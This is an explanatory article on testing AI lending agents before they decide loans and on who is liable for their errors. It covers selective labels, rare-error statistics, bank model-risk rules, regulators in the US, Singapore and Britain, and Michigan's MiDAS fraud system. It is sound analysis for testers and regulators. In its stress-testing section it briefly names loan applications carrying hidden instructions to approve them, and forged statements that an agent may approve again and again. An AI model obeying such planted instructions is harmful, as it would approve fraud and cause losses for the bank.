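# Testing AI agents before they make high-stakes decisions, and who is liable when they err

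## What it means to give an AI agent decision authority

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions, such as sending an order or changing a record, without a person approving each step. Most new agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with software that connects the model to tools. An organisation gives an agent decision authority when it lets the agent's output affect a person or another organisation before any human has approved it. Lenders, employers, public agencies and health insurers have given this authority to automated systems, some of them far simpler than a language model. Before granting it, an organisation needs evidence that the system is fit for the stated use (pre-deployment validation), and somebody has to bear the loss when the system errs anyway.

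### A refused loan

Suppose a baker applies to a bank for a $40,000 loan to replace an oven, submitting a form and six months of scanned bank statements. The bank's AI agent processes the application in a loop, repeatedly planning a step, acting and observing the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent. The agent requests a credit report, extracts monthly income from the scans, compares the figures with the bank's lending rules and calculates a probability of default above the bank's cut-off. It then changes the application's status to "declined" and sends the baker a letter.

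Everything before the status change is analysis, which the bank could discard without affecting anyone. The agent's authority lies in its permission to write to the loan record and send the letter. Reid and colleagues call the software that turns a model's output into actions a "harness", and a bank can insert an approval checkpoint there. The same model, reading the same statements in the same way, then gives advice. A loan officer sees a draft refusal, and nothing happens to the baker until the officer confirms it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, therefore grants or withholds authority. A better model from the provider, the company that builds the system, does not change who makes the final decision.

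In much of business lending, AI still only advises bankers. AI tools score borrowers and draft loan memos before bankers decide, often at banks that have not updated their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Agents are also moving deeper into mortgage lending, where they help lenders cut application times and handle routine servicing, according to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026).

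An agent that only drafts decisions can end up making them, since an officer who confirms three hundred drafts a day examines very few. Authority can also be partial. A bank might let an agent grant small loans and send every refusal to an officer, or do the reverse. The two differ because a wrong approval mostly harms the bank, while a wrong refusal harms the applicant. *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026) reports that even Maik Taro Wehmeyer, chief executive of the decision software company Taktile, thinks agents should not make every financial decision and that companies still need rules, testing and human review where judgment matters.

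### What average accuracy leaves out

The easiest thing to measure about the baker's agent is its average accuracy, the share of past applications it got right. Three further checks cover what this average does not show.

A stress test puts a system under rare, adverse or hostile conditions to find where it fails and how badly. For a lending agent, these might include a sudden rise in unemployment, statements with missing pages, or an application containing hidden instructions to approve it. Average performance can be a misleading guide to how bad the worst cases are. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) scored models of loan default by the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, then compared the average loss with the average over the worst 5 per cent of cases, a measure known in finance as conditional value-at-risk. The trained models had an average loss of about 0.135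 and a worst-5-per-cent loss of about 0.86. A useless forecast that gives every borrower a 50 per cent chance of default scores 0.25 on both. A model incurs a loss near 0.86 when it puts the chance of default at about 7 per cent and the borrower defaults.

A risk appetite is a written statement, approved by those in charge of an organisation, of the kinds and amounts of harm or loss the organisation accepts, with measurable limits. Whether 97 per cent accuracy is good enough depends on how much harm or loss the organisation has decided to accept from the other 3 per cent, and who would bear it. For the lending agent, one limit might be that officers who re-examine 500 refusals each month reverse no more than five, and that the agent loses its authority if they reverse more than ten. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, wants banks to establish the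 limits of delegation, the consequence of errors and who can intervene. Of these, only the consequence of errors concerns the agent's performance rather than the bank.

A bias assessment checks whether decisions or errors differ between groups of people, and whether the organisation can justify any difference. Overall accuracy can hide such differences. Suppose an agent decides 10,000 applications with 95 per cent accuracy. If it is right for 97 per cent of the 9,000 applicants in one group, it is right for only 77 per cent of the 1,000 in the other.

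### Why errors stay hidden

None of these checks works unless somebody eventually learns which decisions were wrong. This is easier in software than in many other fields. Reid and colleagues point out that a program can verify code automatically and coding errors surface quickly, whereas a qualified practitioner has to assess legal work. Lending, hiring and medical coverage are closer to law. Feedback on these decisions is slow, meaning that errors are discovered late, rarely or never. This happens in four ways.

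The simplest problem is that mistakes can take years to show. A builder who skimps on foundations may not find out until cracks appear ten years later, after building forty more houses the same way. A five-year loan can default in its fourth year, by which time an agent that handles a thousand applications a day will have decided more than a million.

When errors are rare, it is hard to tell a good record from a short one. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was written for surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their keyhole operations. A surgeon who has never cut a bile duct in fifty operations may be excellent, or may not have done enough operations for it to happen yet.

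Other errors are discovered only if the victim complains. A supermarket may learn that it has overcharged only from customers who read their receipts. Even among crashes that cause injury, about 32 per cent are never reported to the police, according to a US road-safety agency estimate cited by the robotaxi operator Waymo. The baker has less information than a crash victim. The letter gives a reason for the refusal, but the baker cannot tell from it that the agent misread a scanned 8 as a 3, and may just apply elsewhere.

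The remaining difficulty, and the one statisticians have studied most, is that the decision can determine whether anyone observes the outcome. A bank learns whether borrowers repay the loans it grants, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Machine-learning researchers call the outcome of a case its label, and they call this problem selective labels.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a problem encountered as a graduate student while helping a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. When loan officers had approved an applicant whom the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. When the officers had refused an applicant whom the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. Suppose this second kind of disagreement occurs with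 8 of every 100 applicants. Those eight cases could all be errors by the system, if the applicants would have defaulted, or all errors by the officers, if the applicants would have repaid, and the lender's records are consistent with either.

D'Amour is commenting on a statistical method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials in which officers get AI advice on a randomly chosen set of cases and decide the rest without it. Such a trial can measure exactly how much the advice changes the officers' error rate, because both sets of cases have, on average, the same mix of good and bad borrowers, so the unknown part of the error rate cancels out. But the trial can give only a range for the AI system's error rate if it decided alone. Proof that an agent is a useful adviser is therefore weaker support for letting it decide than it appears.

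Before launch, the bank can check the agent's refusals against loans that officers had approved. After launch, if the agent refuses the baker, there is no loan, so the bank never learns whether the baker would have repaid it. D'Amour observes that a lender loses money on the errors it can see, while the errors it cannot see mainly hurt applicants.

Mansouri uses records from LendingClub, a US online lender, to show how many applications can lack known outcomes. Of 390,644 applications in 2012, 53,367 became loans with known outcomes, leaving 337,277 without any. Judged by its worst 5 per cent of errors on granted loans, a model that gave extra weight to defaults was the best of three. In estimates for all applicants it came last, with a loss of 0.813 against 0.805 and 0.733. Those estimates rely heavily on extrapolation, because 180,903 of the applicants had credit scores below 660, a range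 in which LendingClub had made no loans. They give good reason to distrust the ranking on granted loans, but they don't reliably establish the correct one.

Lenders have long used "reject inference" to fill in the missing outcomes by reweighting or extrapolating from the borrowers they accepted. Mansouri proposes a more candid method, in which the tester states how far the odds of default among refused applicants might differ from the odds among similar applicants who got loans, then computes the lowest and highest worst-case loss compatible with the records. If the odds might differ by a factor of two, for example, a 50 per cent default rate among accepted applicants implies a rate between a third and two thirds among similar refused ones. The model passes if the top of the loss range is under the limit in the bank's risk appetite. More records of the same kind do not shrink the underlying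 range. In simulations, going from 1,000 records to 100,000 cut the total uncertainty from 0.614 to 0.147, but 0.095 would have remained with infinite data. The method's weak point is the factor, which has to come from outside the data.

Bias is also harder to assess. A bank can compare approval rates between groups because every applicant gets a decision, but error rates are harder to compare because it doesn't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that measuring disparity only among accepted people misses any disparity among those the lender rejected. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, warn that testing on the wrong population is especially misleading for measures of fairness. Research reviewed in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention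 Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of lending algorithms for the full pool of applicants.

### How much a clean test record proves

Rarity, unlike selective labels, yields to simple arithmetic. Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The chance of a clean run of *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure rate makes a long clean run improbable, so after seeing one we can rule out high values of *p*. The usual convention is to rule out any value that would have produced the clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that survives, the 95 per cent upper limit, solves

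(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Eypasch and colleagues credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for *n* above 30. A surgeon who has done fifty operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above roughly 6 per cent, but not a lower one.

Suppose the bank wants to rule out a rate of 1 serious error in 10,000 decisions. It needs about 30,000 trials (3/0.0001) without a failure. With one failure, it needs about 47,000. Even if the agent passes, its true error rate could be just under the limit, which would mean up to 100 serious errors in a million decisions a year.

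The classic demonstration of how hard it is to test for rare failures comes from self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no worse than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, the cars would need to travel 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet some 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries and crashes are more common, so a few million miles are enough to test for them.

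A decade later, the calculation has held up well. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the RAND figure. It reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance in its cities, a statistically significant difference. It still has too few miles for a significant comparison of deaths alone.

The bound rests on four assumptions, and a lending agent strains all of them.

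The trials must be independent. If a tester generates 30,000 applications from 300 templates, and the agent either succeeds on every application from a template or fails on all of them, the test contains only 300 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 100.

The test cases must resemble real ones. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's figures come only from urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo says its current cities get no appreciable snow. Similarly, a bank that tests on past borrowers leaves out the people it used to turn away.

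The system must stay the same throughout the trials. Waymo pools miles from many software releases because splitting them up would leave too little data on each, and it relies on a separate safety review for every new release. A language-model agent's behaviour can change overnight if the provider updates the model or the bank rewords an instruction. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials then restarts from zero.

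Finally, testers must be able to recognise a failure when one occurs. A car's sensors can easily detect a crash, but a wrongful refusal looks the same as a correct one. A record of 30,000 refusals with no known errors may therefore include errors that nobody was in a position to find.

An examination can show that an AI agent has certain skills, but it cannot prove that the agent will decide safely. Kalra (2017), in the congressional testimony *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, observed that driving tests have this limit for both people and cars. Kalra found no proven, practical way to establish safety before widespread use, and suggested permitting a small number of vehicles at first, then more once those had proved safe on the road. The equivalent for decisions is staged authority, in which an organisation gradually widens the agent's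 authority and reduces human review as evidence accumulates. This does not reduce the number of trials needed to establish safety, but it limits how many people are exposed while those trials take place.

### What a claimant must prove

Testing cannot rule out every serious error, so some systems that pass will harm people. Whether those people get compensation depends on the kind of liability, because each kind requires different proof.

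Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. According to *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025), a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the claimant harm. The baker might argue that the bank was careless in letting an agent refuse loans without first testing it on scanned statements. The baker would also have to show that a careful bank would have granted the loan, and that the bank owed a duty of care in the first place. Herbosch notes that deployers of AI agents do not always owe one.

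Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm however careful it was, even if its testing record is impeccable. The claimant must prove the harm, its cause, and that the case belongs to a category subject to strict liability, such as blasting with explosives.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for the wrongs of another who acts for it, as an employer is for an employee. The claimant must prove that the employee committed a wrong, that the employment or a similar relationship existed, and that the wrong fell within the employee's work. The employer's own care is no defence, so if a loan officer negligently mishandles the baker's file, the bank can be liable however well it trained the officer. The first requirement is awkward to apply to software because the law treats a program as a thing, which cannot commit a wrong.

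Product liability holds makers and sellers liable for defective products, and parts of it are strict. According to Herbosch, the claimant must show that the agent counts as a product, that the developer sold it, and that a defect in the unaltered agent caused the damage. The claim is against the provider, and it may fail if the bank built the agent itself, since then nobody sold it. Courts have sometimes classified software as a service, though Herbosch expects them to treat AI agents as products.

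A refused loan causes the baker only financial harm, which lawyers call purely economic loss. Negligence law sometimes limits compensation for this kind of loss, and according to Herbosch, product liability law consistently does. A patient physically injured by taking the wrong drug because of an agent's error does not face that limit.

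## Bank lending models: stress tests and risk appetite

Banks were testing statistical models before relying on them long before AI agents existed, and much of the vocabulary of pre-deployment validation comes from banking. The methods only partly suit an agent that grants loans, mostly because feedback on lending decisions is slow or missing.

### How banks came to validate their models

In 1996 the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from the main financial centres agree common standards, allowed banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. A bank could save money by choosing a model that understated its risk, so the Committee required back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with actual results. Each day the bank had to forecast a loss that it expected to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. With a good model, losses should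 exceed the forecast on two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. A bank that had ten or more such days generally had to hold a third more capital.

A bank can check a trading model against 250 results a year, but a model for five-year loans produces very few in its first year, so the bank needs other evidence before using it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997. In April 2011, after a financial crisis in which models had badly underestimated losses on mortgage securities, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted the same guidance in 2017.

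SR 11-7 distinguishes between a model that is wrong and a sound model used for the wrong purpose. A formula that predicts repayment well for credit-card customers may be useless for loans to bakeries. Validation therefore has to test a model for a particular use, and it has three main parts.

The first is conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and data make sense for the job. A validator at the baker's bank might ask why six months of bank statements should predict five years of repayments, and whether the data include any bakeries. Validators can ask these questions before any borrower defaults, so this is the most useful part before launch.

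Ongoing monitoring starts once the model is in use. The bank checks whether applicants still resemble the people in the original data, whether the software is feeding in the right figures, and how often staff override the result.

Outcomes analysis is a more general term for back-testing. If a model gives a group of borrowers a 5 per cent chance of default, about 5 per cent of them should default. If 9 per cent do, the model's estimate was too low. For loans, this evidence arrives late and covers only applicants the bank accepted.

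SR 11-7 also calls for independent challenge of all this work. People who did not build the model and gain nothing from its approval should look for its faults. They need to understand the model and have enough standing in the bank to get those faults fixed.

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase approved a new model that roughly halved the measured risk of a trading unit that was exceeding its risk limits. The unit's trades lost about $6 billion. The bank's own inquiry later found that the model ran on spreadsheets, that staff copied figures into them by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. It also found some evidence that reviewers had hurried because the unit was pressing for approval.

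### Agents fall outside the new guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their model risk guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps conceptual soundness, monitoring and outcomes analysis, but applies them more loosely. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and emphasises fitting model risk management to each bank's size and risks. The OCC says banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply.

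The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes software that only applies fixed rules, because it does not meet the definition of a model.

SR 26-2 covers only part of the decision that the baker's agent makes. It covers statistical models like the formula that turns income and credit history into a probability of default, but not the language model that reads the scanned statements. If the agent misreads an 8 as a 3, the formula still works correctly, and the error occurs in a step that the guidance doesn't cover.

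American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, argues that regulators were right to stop applying the old framework rigidly to language models, because uncertainty about compliance was slowing careful projects. It says they should have replaced the framework, since examiners will still ask a bank how it tests its agents and who challenges them. The article also cautions against relying on the label "guidance", because the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule.

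By June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination, according to Quartz (2026), which cites a Reuters report. They asked what technical limits banks place on their AI systems, how human review works, and whether the bank can shut a system down in an emergency. At that point they were mostly gathering facts and had not required any particular practice. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. In September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, as reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

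The fullest federal statement on agents so far is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners dated 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework also covers ordinary lending agents. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology. A crude rule-based agent that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach matches the distinction between deciding and advising, and it improves on SR 26-2, whose coverage depends on the type of software.

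Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank might do before launch. The bank could document what the agent is and is not for, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a human should review or suspend it. The bank could also assess how reversible the agent's decisions are. After launch, it might monitor for rare events that cause serious harm as well as average performance. Almost all of these steps are worded as options, using "may" or "could". Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards, and it guides examiners at only one of the three agencies.

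In April the agencies had also promised to issue a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". By early December there was no public sign of it. A US bank that lets an agent decide loans can therefore expect detailed questions from its examiner, but there is no federal standard for validating agents.

### Writing down how much loss is acceptable

A bank uses its risk appetite statement to set how many bad loans it will accept. The standard account of these statements is *Principles for an Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the large economies.

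The Board starts with risk capacity, the most risk a bank can take on before it breaches its capital or liquidity requirements or its obligations to depositors, customers and others. A bank sets its risk appetite within that capacity. For example, a bank that could survive a $50 million loss might decide to risk only $20 million. The bank then divides its appetite into limits for each business line and type of risk, so that the manager of small-business lending knows how much risk to take.

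The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief finance officer develop the risk appetite framework with the board of directors, which approves it. Managers of each business line must stay within their limits, and internal auditors check whether the framework works. The risk appetite statement should also cover risks that are hard to quantify, such as misconduct.

The following example, which is invented, turns a board's appetite into a limit on an agent. The agent grants loans of $10,000 each. When a borrower defaults, the bank loses 60 per cent of the loan, or $6,000. The board will accept a total loss of $3 million from the agent's lending, and it wants to stay within that figure even in a bad recession, in which it assumes 8 per cent of borrowers would default. Ignoring interest, each loan then carries a stressed loss of

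$10,000 × 0.60 × 0.08 = $480,

and the largest number of loans that fits the board's limit is

$3,000,000 ÷ $480 = 6,250.

The agent may therefore make at most 6,250 loans, worth $62.5 million, before the first group matures. Until then the bank has little evidence about how the agent's borrowers repay, so it must rely on the assumed 8 per cent. An agent that approves a thousand loans a day would reach this limit in its first week. If the loans run for three years, the limit averages about 40 loans a week.

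This is a form of staged authority in which the stages are calculated. The allowance depends on the agent's test results only through the assumed default rate, and it keeps the loss tolerable if the tests missed a moderately serious problem.

When the first loans mature, the bank can compare actual defaults with the forecast. But three years without a recession show only how borrowers repay in ordinary times. If 3 per cent default, the bank has grounds to expect 3 per cent in another calm period. It has learned much less about a recession, so it should be slow to replace the 8 per cent with a lower figure.

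### Testing forwards and backwards

The 8 per cent comes from a scenario test. The bank describes a plausible bad event, such as a recession in which unemployment doubles, and estimates what would happen to its loans. If the scenario is too mild, the bank could underestimate its losses. If 12 per cent of borrowers defaulted instead, a full portfolio of 6,250 loans would lose $4.5 million, 50 per cent more than the board accepted.

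Even well-resourced forecasters can misjudge how severe a downturn will be. In early 2009 the Federal Reserve and other US regulators tested the 19 largest US bank holding companies against a scenario they called "more adverse", in which unemployment averaged 8.9 per cent that year. The actual average was 9.3 per cent. For 2010 the scenario assumed 10.3 per cent, which was above the actual average of 9.6 per cent.

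In a reverse stress test, the tester starts from a loss the bank could not accept and looks for anything that would cause it, so there is no need to guess the bad event first. British regulators began requiring these tests after the financial crisis. The starting point is usually the failure of the whole firm, but the method works just as well for a single agent.

If 3 per cent of the invented bank's borrowers default in an ordinary year, the full portfolio loses about $1.1 million. The bank already knows that its losses would exceed the $3 million limit if a recession pushed defaults above 8 per cent. Fraud could also break the limit, even without a recession. A fraudster who borrows $10,000 and vanishes costs the bank the whole amount, so 191 such loans, about 3 per cent of the portfolio, would bring the total loss to $3 million when added to the ordinary defaults.

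That result changes what the bank should test. A loan officer is unlikely to fall for the same forged bank statement 191 times, because officers talk to each other and get suspicious, but an agent may approve every copy. Once a criminal finds a forgery that works, they could use up the limit in a day. The bank might cap daily approvals or check for applications that look too similar. A recession scenario would not have suggested either measure.

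Mansouri measured the worst errors among past LendingClub loans, which helps with borrowers who look safe but default. Past loans don't include types of forgery that haven't been invented yet, so a bank also needs people to think of ways it could lose $3 million, though they will miss some.

### Good borrowers whom the agent refuses

The loss limit covers only loans that the agent grants. Suppose the agent in the same invented bank also refuses 4,000 applicants. Because of selective labels, the bank cannot tell from its records how many of them would have repaid. The agent can even stay under the $3 million limit by refusing more people, since the limit does not measure the harm to them.

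The most direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of the refused applicants. Suppose the bank lends to 5 per cent of the 4,000, or 200 people, and 40 of them default. The bank can then estimate that about 20 per cent of all refused applicants would have defaulted and roughly 3,200 would have repaid. Allowing for chance in a sample of that size, the true default rate is probably between 15 and 26 per cent.

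This does not make 3,200 refusals wrong. If a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 in interest and a default costs $6,000, lending breaks even when 1 borrower in 7 (about 14 per cent) defaults. At 20 per cent, the bank would lose money by lending to the group as a whole. It would be useful to find a subgroup that repays far better than the agent predicted, such as applicants who sent scanned statements, but 200 loans is a small sample to divide up. If 20 of the borrowers had sent scans and one of them defaulted, the true default rate for scan-senders could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25 per cent.

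The bank loses $80,000 on the trial, because the 40 defaults cost $240,000 and the 160 repaid loans bring in $160,000. The effect on the risk limit is larger. If 40 per cent of these riskier borrowers would default in a recession, the 200 trial loans carry a stressed loss of $480,000. That uses up 16 per cent of the board's $3 million limit, so the agent has to make 1,000 fewer ordinary loans. The trial also damages the credit records of the 40 people who default on loans the bank had reason to think they could not afford.

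A bank can cut these costs by making test loans only to applicants just below the cut-off, who are less likely to default and more likely to have been refused wrongly. But it then learns little about applicants far below the cut-off, including any whom the agent put there by misreading a document. The bank should first have loan officers re-examine a random sample of refusals, because this catches misread figures within days and puts no borrower at risk. However, an officer who agrees with the agent may be making the same mistake, and the bank can find out whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan.

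The OCC tells examiners that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI, since AI adds to existing risks such as credit and compliance. This makes sense for defaults, because a dollar lost on an agent's loan is the same as a dollar lost on an officer's. It works less well for wrongful refusals, which cost the bank only profit it never sees and so can easily end up under no limit. A board that cares about wrongful refusals has to set a separate limit for them and fund trial loans to refused applicants to measure how often they occur.

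### Singapore asks boards to set an appetite for AI

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued AI guidelines that put more responsibility on boards. They cover every financial institution and every form of AI, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that they expressly include AI agents. Under the guidelines, boards and senior managers should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, which includes setting a clear risk appetite, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The other main expectations are to manage risks throughout a system's life, manage risks from outside suppliers, and match the effort to the risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

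The guidelines' provisions on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability apply a year later. A board will therefore have to set its risk appetite before the detailed controls on individual systems apply. That order makes some sense, because a tester cannot say whether an agent has failed until somebody has defined failure. The danger is that for a year the board will be basing its risk appetite on guesswork about systems whose controls are still incomplete.

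The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) sets expectations and leaves each firm to decide how to meet them. Its November 2025 draft guidelines on AI risk management were meant to complement its existing 2018 principles on fairness, according to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*. Under those principles, firms should not use automated decisions that systematically disadvantage any person or group unless they can justify doing so, which is roughly what a bias assessment checks.

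In March 2026, a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other companies published an AI risk management handbook with the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS). One of its 17 recommendations, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*, is that firms build AI risks into their overall risk framework and risk appetite. This is compatible with the OCC's position, because a bank can add AI to its existing risk appetite statement without writing a separate one.

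Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a July white paper that goes further towards enforcement. Under the framework, checkpoints verify and record each action an agent proposes before the agent takes it, so that its actions stay within a set mandate and risk limits. Firms have tried such checkpoints in payments, wealth management, compliance reviews and other areas. In the invented bank, a checkpoint would count loans and block the 6,251st. It would not help a creditworthy baker whom the agent refuses, because refusals don't count towards the limit.

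MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents, Tan reports.

### Britain considers testing the whole market

A bank can test its own agent thoroughly and still miss a danger that comes from other banks using the same one. In January 2026 the UK Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise financial policy, called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, to run AI-specific stress tests. These would look for such dangers and prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems. The Committee accused both regulators of a "wait and see" approach, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026).

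According to The Paypers' *FCA and Bank of England urged to adopt AI stress tests*, witnesses had told the Committee that many firms rely on a few American AI and cloud providers, and that automated trading systems might all sell at once in a crisis. Something similar could happen in lending. Suppose two banks each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of good applicants. If their errors are unrelated, only 1 good applicant in 400 will be refused by both. If both use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each, that rises to 1 in 20. The baker's best remedy after a bad decision is to apply elsewhere, which would not help if the other bank made the same mistake. Neither bank could tell from its own records that the other was refusing the same good applicants.

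Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, welcomed the inquiry in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* but denied that the Bank was taking a wait-and-see approach. Bank officials had already said in January that work to assess AI was under way. The FCA promised to study the findings and repeated its view that rigid rules for AI may be hard to keep up to date with the technology, as The Paypers reported. That is a fair objection to detailed rules, but it has little force against stress tests, because a regulator can change a scenario every year and so update a test more easily than a rulebook.

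The Committee published formal replies from the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA on 16 April (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). It had also asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year who within a firm should be accountable for harm caused through AI, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). A market-wide test would not settle that question or show any single bank whether its agent reads bank statements correctly.

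### Paperwork, and harm to people who never agreed

A board can approve a risk appetite statement every year and never look at it again, and JPMorgan's losses are a reason to be cynical about such statements. Its trading unit had plenty of limits, but US Senate investigators found that it breached them more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Managers responded to the warnings by raising limits or changing the way they measured risk.

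An automatic block stops people ignoring warnings, but they can still change the measurement. In the invented bank, a manager who wants to make more loans can keep the board's $3 million limit and lower the assumed default rate from 8 to 6 per cent. The stressed loss on each loan then falls to $360 and the cap rises to 8,333 loans, although the borrowers have not changed. So the board, or a risk officer who does not share in the lending profits, has to approve the scenario as well as the limit. With both protections, nobody can get round the written risk appetite without doing something visible.

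The moral objection is harder to answer. The shareholders whose $3 million is at risk chose to invest and will profit if the agent does well, but a refused applicant had no say in the limit and doesn't profit. Once a board writes that it will tolerate 1 wrongful refusal in every 100, the limit can start to look like permission to refuse some applicants wrongly.

Every lender wrongly refuses some applicants, including lenders that rely on human loan officers, whether or not it writes down how many such errors it will tolerate. Leaving the figure out protects nobody, while writing it down gives an examiner something to dispute. Morrison Foerster notes that, under the OCC's framework, using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. A bank therefore cannot excuse illegal discrimination by allowing for it in its risk appetite. The Financial Stability Board's definition of risk capacity also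 includes a bank's obligations to customers, so a risk appetite that covers only the bank's own losses is incomplete even by banking's own standard.

This reply works only if someone outside the bank sees the figure. Risk appetite statements are mostly internal, so refused applicants will rarely read one. A bank also has a reason to keep its tolerance for wrongful refusals vague or omit it, since the baker's lawyer could quote it in court.

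## Michigan's automated fraud findings: authority without validation

A bank loses its own money when its agent makes bad loans, so it has a reason to limit them even without a regulator. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had no such reason to limit its fraud findings. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which accused benefit claimants of fraud, fined them and collected the money, often without any human decision. The penalties and interest went into a state fund that grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

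MiDAS was much simpler than a modern AI agent because it followed fixed rules written by people, but it had full authority to make decisions.

### From a payroll record to a seized tax refund

Judge Alice Batchelder described the process in a partial dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. Her account relies on the trial court's record, and judges hearing that kind of appeal take disputed facts in the claimants' favour.

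An investigation usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS compared someone's benefits with their wages. The wage records covered whole quarters, so MiDAS spread each total evenly over 13 weeks. Batchelder gives the example of Mary Doe, who draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would record $100 for every week of the quarter, making it look as if she had worked in January while claiming to be unemployed.

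MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, which did not contain the word "fraud" and had to reach the agency within ten days. One question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored the answer "no". The result depended on which of eight answers the claimant chose to a second question, about why they had felt entitled to benefits. Three of the answers, including "I needed the money", led to a finding of fraud. Four led to a demand for repayment without a fraud finding, and "Other" took the case out of the automatic process. There was no option for a claimant who had been out of work and eligible. If no reply came, MiDAS found fraud by default. The US Department of Labor later concluded that most of the automatic findings arose this way.

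Three separate letters followed, containing the fraud finding, the reason for the alleged overpayment, and the bill. The penalty was four times the benefits, while most states charged 10 to 15 per cent, and interest ran at 1 per cent a month. If MiDAS flagged $400 of Doe's benefits four years later, she would owe the $400, a $1,600 penalty and $1,232 in interest, a total of $3,232. She would have 30 days to appeal before the finding became final. If she didn't pay, the system would start taking her tax refunds and part of her wages.

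### Letters that did not arrive

MiDAS searched back six years, so many of the people it accused had stopped claiming benefits long before. The software addressed letters to the old address it had on file, or sent an email telling people to check an online account they no longer used. According to Batchelder, the post office returned thousands of letters as undeliverable, and many others sat unsent at the agency. People who did get a letter could phone for more information, but state auditors found that the agency left more than 90 per cent of those calls unanswered.

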